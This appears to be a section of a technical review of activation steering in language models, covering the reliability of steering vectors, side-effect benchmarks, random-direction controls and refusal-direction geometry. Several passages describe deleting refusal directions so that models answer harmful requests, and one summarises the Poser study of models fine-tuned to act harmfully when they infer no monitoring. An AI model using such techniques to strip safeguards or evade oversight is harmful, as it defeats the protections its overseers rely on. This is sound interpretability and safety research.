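*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the training activations could predict which vectors would be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) extended the analysis. Both studies used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, computing each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions.

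Steering moved about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. For the six most steerable datasets, the average share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. For the six least steerable, it was around half. None of the seven ways of writing the prompts was clearly best, and adding instructions or worked examples didn't solve the problem. Vectors from different prompt styles had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

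One predictor of the steering effect was how well a dataset's training differences agreed. Datasets with better agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved backward. Each pair of training examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are just as long, most of their length cancels out. The average is then only (1, 0), and the cosines are 0.32.

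The individual difference vectors were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. This implies that the typical cosine between a difference vector and the average was roughly 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable, so the vectors agreed only moderately in direction even in the most steerable datasets.

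Differences in steering strength could explain some of the smaller effects in datasets with poor agreement. Braun mostly added the raw average with a multiplier of 1, and poor agreement shortens that average, so these datasets also got weaker edits. Weaker edits are less likely to explain the backward shifts, since weakening an edit shouldn't usually reverse its effect.

The other predictor was d′, the measure of class separation that Hundia and colleagues used to rank layers. Steering worked more reliably on datasets with a higher d′. In a poorly steerable dataset, the classes overlapped heavily along the difference-in-means direction used for steering, but a trained linear classifier could separate them with little overlap.

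Braun notes that these are correlations and that a third factor, such as whether the model has a coherent linear representation of the behavior, could cause both the high values on these measures and the reliable steering. The tests cover only one 7-billion-parameter model and two-option questions. But both measures take little compute and can be calculated before steering, and a low value is a good reason to expect uneven results.

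### Differences between behaviors

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025, previously titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak compared 50 behaviors of five kinds in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each steering vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the replies showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. They also prompted the same model to adopt each behavior.

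| Kind of behavior | Example | Score with steering | Score with prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | Sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth kind, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, but it was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

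Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This fits the chess results, where adding a skill vector couldn't give the models chess knowledge they lacked. But the ranking changes even within the study. In its sweep of steering coefficients, character types and styles reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower. Only the poor result for public figures appeared in both comparisons. The table also has no scores for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how far steering moved each behavior.

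Steering also produced much less coherent answers than prompting, with an average coherence score of 49.3 compared with about 88, and less relevant ones, at 44.0 compared with around 80. This damage may explain some of the apparent successes. Hallucination, for example, scored more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and a judge could easily mistake a rambling, irrelevant answer for a hallucinated one.

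The researchers also varied the number of examples used to compute a vector. Vectors from few examples produced the strongest behavior at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher ones. They attribute this to lower noise in the larger samples. Their plotted results cover only one persona, a vegan. However, the gap between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples. If they didn't rescale the vectors, the same coefficient made a weaker edit with more data, which would make higher coefficients easier to tolerate even if the direction were no better.

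Bas and Novak found that separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict steering success across the 50 behaviors (r = −0.045). This may not contradict Braun, because the two studies measured separation differently. Bas and Novak used the gap between the averages without dividing by the spread. A gap of 3 gives a d′ of 3 if each class has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 6, in which case the classes overlap heavily.

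### Changes in other behaviors

An edit can work on its target and still change behaviors that no one meant to touch. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, measured such side effects in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five steering methods to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then tested each edited model on the benchmark's other behaviors. If c₁ to cₙ are the changes on the n datasets outside the target, the size of the side effects is

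√((c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²) / n)

Squaring stops opposite changes from canceling. A rise of 10 points on one dataset and a fall of 10 on another average to zero, but this formula gives 10.

Side effects were largest on social behaviors, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, and on moral and political judgments. They exceeded 10 points in Llama and were about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points. Steering against hallucination moved political answers left in Gemma and right in Llama, so testing one model wouldn't have predicted the side effect in the other. The overall pattern was similar in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where refusal steering affected social behaviors most.

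These figures come from edits that passed the KL-divergence limit Siu and colleagues adopted from Arditi and colleagues, which rules out edits that change the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, the edits against refusal and hallucination worked better, but the side effects often more than doubled. Steering only the prompts whose activations resembled the target cases reduced the side effects again with little downside, though it worked poorly for bias because ordinary prompts also triggered the edit.

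All the targets in the benchmark involve suppression, so the benchmark can't show whether producing a behavior has larger side effects. Siu and colleagues left out adding the refusal direction because it tends to make a model refuse everything, and because the models already refused nearly all the harmful prompts. The earlier tests of producing refusal counted refusals of harmless prompts as successes, so a high score on them doesn't mean the edit was selective.

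### What a random direction controls for

*From Behavior to Mechanism* gives a good example of a deletion with a control, using the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The prompts are requests mildly at odds with the model's values, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. On 42 of 100 such prompts, the model asked for clarification instead of answering. The paper's term for this is derailing.

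The researcher computed a difference-in-means direction from half of the prompts, using activations at layer 40 just before the reply began. They deleted this direction at every layer while the model answered the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. In a third run, they deleted a random direction in the same way.

| Test prompts | Derailing replies, no edit | Fitted direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
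|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Other 50 | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Every run used the same prompts, so one can also count how many got better or worse, which the average hides. Deleting the fitted direction stopped derailing on 14 prompts in the first half and started it on only 2. In the other half, it stopped derailing on 18 and started it on none.

Deleting the random direction changed the wording of 42 replies in the first half and 44 in the second, which shows that the edit was running. But as in Leung's experiment, deleting a random direction is a much smaller edit than deleting the fitted one. Here the random deletion typically removed about 1% of the activation's norm. A change that small can still alter an early word in a reply, which then changes the text that follows. To make a control of equal size, one could record how much the fitted deletion removes at each layer and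 subtract the same amounts along a random direction.

The study also added the fitted direction at layer 40, at strengths up to about the activation's norm. The share of derailing replies rose steadily from 0% at the most negative strength, through 40% with no edit, to 86% at the most positive. The experiment had no random-direction control, but the two signs partly control for each other. Adding and subtracting the direction disturb the activation by the same amount, so damage alone would be unlikely to push the behavior in opposite directions.

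Steering a model along a random direction can raise or lower its benchmark scores, even though the direction has nothing to do with the intended concept. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 10 to 33 points, averaged over 11 tasks, when the steering method adapted its strength to the input. With a simpler method, random directions gave modest gains on a few tests.

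One random direction also can't show how much the effects of random directions vary. If the fitted direction were no different from the random ones, the chance that it would have a larger effect than all n of them is 1/(n + 1). That is 50% for one random direction, 9% for ten and 1% for a hundred. Galeone and colleagues used 100 in their test of output format, while Leung and *From Behavior to Mechanism* used one in each run. A single control is more convincing when its effect is close to zero and the fitted direction's effect is very large, as in the two studies that used one, but testing more random directions would settle the matter with little extra work.

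### When damage looks like suppression

Suppose a model shows a behavior in 80 of 100 replies, and an edit turns a random half of the replies into nonsense without affecting the behavior in the rest. The behavior now appears in 40 replies, which looks like a large suppression effect.

| Replies out of 100 | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent, with the behavior | 80 | 40 |
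| Coherent, without the behavior | 20 | 10 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 50 |

Among coherent replies, the rate is 80% both before and after. But reporting only that rate can also mislead, because an edit might mostly ruin replies that would have shown the behavior. Studies should therefore report all three counts. In chess, the share of legal moves plays a similar role.

Such damage occurs in practice. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, tested random planes on several models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Closer reading showed that some apparent effects were incoherent or irrelevant text.

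Judge error can create the same illusion even when the text is fluent. If p is the true rate of a behavior, s the share of real cases the judge catches, and f the share of other replies it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true fall from 80% to 20% is measured as a fall from 74% to 26%. The judge therefore understates the effect if its error rates are the same before and after the edit. But an edit can also make the behavior harder to recognize, for example by changing its wording. If s drops to 0.5 while the true rate stays at 80%, the measured rate falls from 74% to 42%.

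A judge's missed cases matter most when the behavior is common, as it is before an attempt to suppress it, while wrongly flagged replies matter more when the behavior is rare, as it is before an attempt to produce it. Damaged text usually causes a judge to miss the behavior, which makes suppression look more effective than it is. The exceptions are behaviors that resemble damage, such as hallucinating or playing chess badly, because a broken model can then look like a successfully steered one.

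To guard against judge error, *From Behavior to Mechanism* had six models label each reply and used the most common label. In a separate check, repeating the original judge prompt reproduced 96.3% of the labels. Removing a note about what each item was designed to test lowered this to 86.6%, so the note had influenced the judges. The judges also agreed much less on the kind of prompt used in the deletion experiment (a kappa of 0.533) than on versions that explicitly pressured the model (0.893), although telling derailing from answering may be easier than choosing among all the labels.

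The same judges also labeled the replies from the random-direction run. Most of these replies differed from the unedited ones, but only 4 of 100 labels changed, compared with 34 after deleting the fitted direction. Ordinary changes in wording and judge noise are therefore too small to explain the result. Damage to the model is harder to rule out, because an incoherent reply would no longer count as derailing. The study reports fluent text at both extremes of the addition experiment but gives no separate coherence score for the deletions.

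## One direction or several, and what a result can claim

A good control can show that a particular direction matters, but not whether a different direction would have worked as well or whether editing several together would have worked better. Both possibilities limit what a single vector's success or failure can establish.

### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues measured how many directions it takes to control refusal. They define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the dimension of the smallest subspace that reliably produces the behavior when added and suppresses it when deleted. A subspace contains every combination of a set of directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. Adding directions up to that number should improve control, or at least not weaken it, and adding more should help little. Refusal is therefore one-dimensional if a single direction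 both produces and suppresses it and extra directions hardly help.

Extra directions make deletion a bigger edit, but with addition they only give the experimenter more vectors to choose from. Adding 3 units along (1, 0) and 4 along (0, 1) is the same as adding 5 along (0.6, 0.8), so addition in a five-dimensional subspace still adds one fixed vector to every activation. Deleting the direction (1, 0, 0) from (3, 4, 5) leaves (0, 4, 5), and deleting (0, 1, 0) as well leaves (0, 0, 5).

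### Refusing for safety and refusing on instruction

Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request because of its training. In instructed refusal, it declines even a harmless request because the prompt tells it to refuse everything.

For each kind, the researchers took 200 pairs of examples, subtracted the activations within each pair, and used three methods to extract 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions from the differences. K-means sorts the differences into groups and averages each group, so with one group it gives the ordinary difference-in-means vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences are largest. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference.

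They tested addition on 50 harmless questions, after choosing the layer and strengths on separate prompts. They tested deletion on 50 prompts in each of four settings:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

One direction was enough to produce and suppress safety refusal in both models, as Arditi and colleagues had found in others. All three extraction methods worked in Qwen, but only K-means and SVD worked in Llama. PCA can fail because it subtracts the average difference, which may remove the vector that steers. If two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). PCA then returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction.

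Even five directions did not reliably control instructed refusal. In Llama, the K-means results mostly stopped improving after three directions, and deletion didn't suppress refusal in any of the four settings. In Qwen, deletion changed how often the model refused but also made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's directions are entangled with more general abilities. However, Qwen also became less coherent when they deleted three or five of the safety directions, so some of the damage may come from deleting that much of the activation.

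The researchers also found the directions for the two kinds of refusal differently. The safety directions came from the last token of a prompt, before the model replied. The instructed-refusal directions came from the last token of a finished reply, which was the weakest source overall in the experiments by Hundia and colleagues. The deletions also covered only the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have restored what was removed. When Che and Li deleted their direction for instructed refusal at every layer and token of Gemma 2 2B-IT, refusal fell sharply, so this kind of refusal can depend substantially on one direction, at least in that model.

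The result of a cross-test by Wang and colleagues is harder to explain by the choice of tokens. Deleting the safety directions stopped safety refusals but had little effect when the model was following an instruction to refuse. The two kinds of refusal must therefore depend on at least partly different information in the edited layers.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* divides refusal further, into 11 categories, including hate speech, assistance with crimes, incomplete requests, and "humanizing" questions that treat the model as a person. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

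In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, since directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. Yet adding almost any direction had much the same effect. The test set was built so that the unedited models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. With a direction added, the models refused at least 85% of both kinds in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%.

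These strengths were high enough to hide differences between the directions, because each one made the model refuse nearly everything. At a lower strength in Gemma, refusal of benign prompts ranged from 38% with the humanizing direction to 82% with the direction for unqualified professional advice.

The directions also changed the models' stated reasons for refusing. When the researchers added the humanizing direction, all of Gemma's refusals of 25 harmful requests referred to the model's limitations, such as having no body. With the professional-advice direction, they all referred to safety or ethics. The choice of direction had less effect on Llama's stated reasons.

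Deletion gave less uniform results. For some of the categories, the table shows the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers deleted one direction.

| Examples used to find the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing questions | 0.4% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.0% | 17.6% | 1.3% |
| Hate speech | 0.4% | 19.1% | 6.5% |
| Assistance with crimes | 14.1% | 39.1% | 48.3% |
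| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 4.0% | 32.9% | 73.5% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The mixed direction in the last row is still a single direction. Someone who had tried only the other directions in Gemma might have concluded that its refusals depend on several directions at once, even though one direction from different examples suppressed most of them. The mixed direction also used different benign prompts, so combining the categories may not be the only reason it worked.

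### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for regions of directions that control refusal. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to find a direction that met three goals. Deleting it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

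They then optimized several perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ together, so that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

would also control refusal. Such a region is a concept cone. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and deleted them one at a time. More of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions rose, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance was considerably worse with more than four dimensions.

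Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But five perpendicular directions fit easily in 1,536 dimensions, so width alone doesn't explain the difference.

A cone of several dimensions is consistent with a steering dimensionality of one, because each direction in the cone can work alone. For example, suppose activations have components x and y, and the model refuses when the score 0.6x + 0.8y exceeds 3.5. A harmful prompt gives (3, 4) and a harmless one gives (0, 0).

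| Edit | Activation before → after | Score after | Model refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete x | (3, 4) → (0, 4) | 3.2 | No |
| Delete y | (3, 4) → (3, 0) | 1.8 | No |
| Add 6 along x | (0, 0) → (6, 0) | 3.6 | Yes |
| Add 6 along y | (0, 0) → (0, 6) | 4.8 | Yes |

The x and y directions are perpendicular, but each can suppress and produce refusal, and so can every direction between them. These directions form a cone even though the model has only one rule for refusing. Finding a cone therefore doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

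#### Are the directions independent?

Wollschläger and colleagues argue for several mechanisms, based on further tests. They first showed that perpendicular directions can interact. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting an optimized direction reduced the activation's alignment with the perpendicular difference-in-means direction in later layers, and deleting the difference-in-means direction reduced alignment with the optimized one.

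They then searched for directions that don't interact in this way, so that deleting one leaves the activation's cosine with the other almost unchanged at every layer. They found several. Deleting any one of them suppressed refusal more than deleting a random direction did, although those found later had weaker effects. Deleting several together suppressed refusal more than deleting one, and deleting four or more suppressed it more than deleting the difference-in-means direction.

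This is good evidence that the directions carry different information, but the two-component example could give the same result. In that example, deleting x doesn't change y, and deleting both lowers the score from 5 to 0, more than deleting either one alone. Several separate signals may therefore feed one mechanism.

One linear score can explain only a limited number of perpendicular directions, because their squared cosines with the score's direction can't add up to more than 1. Five directions could each have a cosine of 0.45, but 800 could each have only about 0.035. In an informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, gradient descent found roughly 800 perpendicular vectors that each made the model write computer code. A single linear score is unlikely to explain that many. These vectors were also much longer than the original vector whose effect they reproduced, and the ones the experimenter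 shortened to its length no longer worked, so they may reveal little about what normally makes the model write code.

### When the method of finding a vector is at fault

Optimization searches directly for a vector that changes the output, instead of averaging activations to find where two sets of examples differ. Wollschläger and colleagues found that adding their optimized directions produced refusal more effectively than adding difference-in-means vectors of the same length. Deleting the optimized directions also did less damage. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, deleting the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score by 8.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the optimized direction. In Qwen2.5-3B the two drops were nearly equal, at 3.0 and 2.7.

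*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that learned vectors need more training, are harder to interpret and have more settings to tune. They can also behave strangely. For example, Hewitt trained one vector to produce four tasks at four strengths.

#### A vector that worked the same way with either sign

Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), in *Poser*, fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B to choose between a benign and a harmful action in role-play scenarios. Half always chose the benign action, and the other half chose the harmful one when the prompt implied that nobody would catch them.

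Clymer and colleagues wanted a direction that would make these models act as if it were safe to misbehave. They compared prompts that described ordinary monitoring with versions that described much stricter monitoring, computed a difference-in-means vector, and added it at a middle layer. The models trained to misbehave then chose more harmful actions. But subtracting the vector or adding random noise of the same length had a similar effect, so they concluded that the vector was probably just disturbing the model. If they had tested only addition, the vector would have seemed to produce the behavior successfully.

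A later experiment on one of these models instead optimized a vector using a single prompt on which the model behaved well. The table shows how often the best such vector reversed the model's choice on test prompts.

| Unedited model's choice | Reversed when the vector was added | Reversed when it was subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Harmful | 15.9% | 83.4% |

Unlike noise, this vector had opposite effects when added and subtracted. Results varied with the training prompt, so the best vector had a stronger effect than a typical one would. Still, it shows that this model had a direction that worked both ways. The difference-in-means vector failed because of how Clymer and colleagues found it.

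The choice of prompts is a likely reason. *Poser*'s rules allowed only prompts on which the models behaved well, so the models were about to choose the benign action on both sides of each comparison. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that effective vectors tend to come from activations that reflect what the model is about to do, rather than from text that looks like the target behavior. The same problem could have weakened the instructed-refusal directions that Wang and colleagues took from the ends of replies, where the model had already finished refusing.

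#### When optimization fails too

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on arithmetic puzzles. The model has to combine some of six numbers to reach a target and write out its search, including dead ends. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. If it starts by multiplying 6 by 75, it may have to go back.

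Linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be right. Their score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was well above chance early in the search and reached about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then tried to make a correct final answer more likely by steering with vectors from probes, differences in means and direct optimization. They varied the layer, component, token position, strength, sign and number of attention heads.

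None of the vectors consistently helped. In one comparison on 256 problems, the optimized vector and the difference-in-means vector each corrected five answers, but the optimized vector made three correct answers incorrect and the difference-in-means vector made four incorrect. Steering more often during the search changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest that methods based on nonlinear structure may work better. A simpler explanation is that the right move depends on the numbers in the puzzle, while a fixed vector pushes the model the same way on every puzzle. The training objective may also have been a poor match for the test, because a vector can make a given correct answer more likely without helping the model find one through its own search.

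### What success and failure can show

A successful edit shows that at least one direction works in that model, at that strength and location, on prompts like the ones tested. Other directions may work too, as the concept cones show. Success also doesn't show what the direction represents, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this.

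Adding a small edit αv to the activation changes the model's output by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. If a vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv. To this approximation, steering with v or v + u gives the same output, so no behavioral test can distinguish them. For example, if the activation has two coordinates and the output depends only on the first, steering with (1, 0) has the same effect as steering with (1, 5).

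The argument is limited because J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another, and because the approximation becomes less accurate as edits get stronger. The experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector left classifier scores for traits such as formality almost unchanged, but that vector may have been too short to matter. In a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector shifted the next-token logits about as much as the steering vector itself did.

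A failed edit rules out only the combinations of direction, strength, layer and tokens the researchers tried. Testing 5 directions at 10 strengths, 20 layers and 3 choices of tokens requires 3,000 tests, but covers only five directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Optimization searches much more widely, so its failure is more informative, though gradient descent can miss a good vector or optimize the wrong objective. A single direction can also fail because the behavior needs several signals together, as may be true of backtracking.

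Nonlinear edits might work where every fixed vector fails. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps around the circle average to zero. No single added vector can move every day forward by one, but rotating the activation by about 51 degrees does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes earlier experiments that edited days along a circle and numbers along a helix.

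The success or failure of a linear edit doesn't establish whether a model stores a behavior as one direction, several directions, or a curve. *Where Steering Signals Come From* keeps its claims suitably narrow by limiting its conclusions to additive steering and listing the untested kinds of intervention and model.

### Two claims rewritten

An overbroad claim about suppression might be:

> Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stores refusal in a single direction, and deleting it removes the behavior.

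Leung's results support a narrower version:

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, deleting one direction chosen from layer 14 lowered refusal of harmful test prompts from 100% to 0%. With new prompts and a recomputed direction, refusal fell to 12%. Deleting a random direction left refusal at 100% both times.

The new version omits any claim about storage, because other directions might work as well and the model might combine several signals. It also omits the claim that the behavior is gone, because some refusals remained in the second sample and the test didn't cover refusal for other reasons.

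An overbroad claim about failure to produce a behavior might be:

> Small transformers have no direction for correct reasoning, so steering can't improve their answers.

The results from Nwadike and colleagues contradict the first half, since their probes found directions that predict correct answers. For the second half, they support only this:

In one 3-million-parameter transformer trained on arithmetic puzzles, steering with fixed vectors did not consistently improve final answers at the layers, positions and strengths tested. The vectors came from probes, differences in means and optimization.

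The claim should also include how large an improvement the test could have missed. The edit corrected five answers and spoiled three, a net gain of 2 in 256, or 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to +2.9. A large benefit from this edit is therefore unlikely, but a gain of one or two points would still fit the data.
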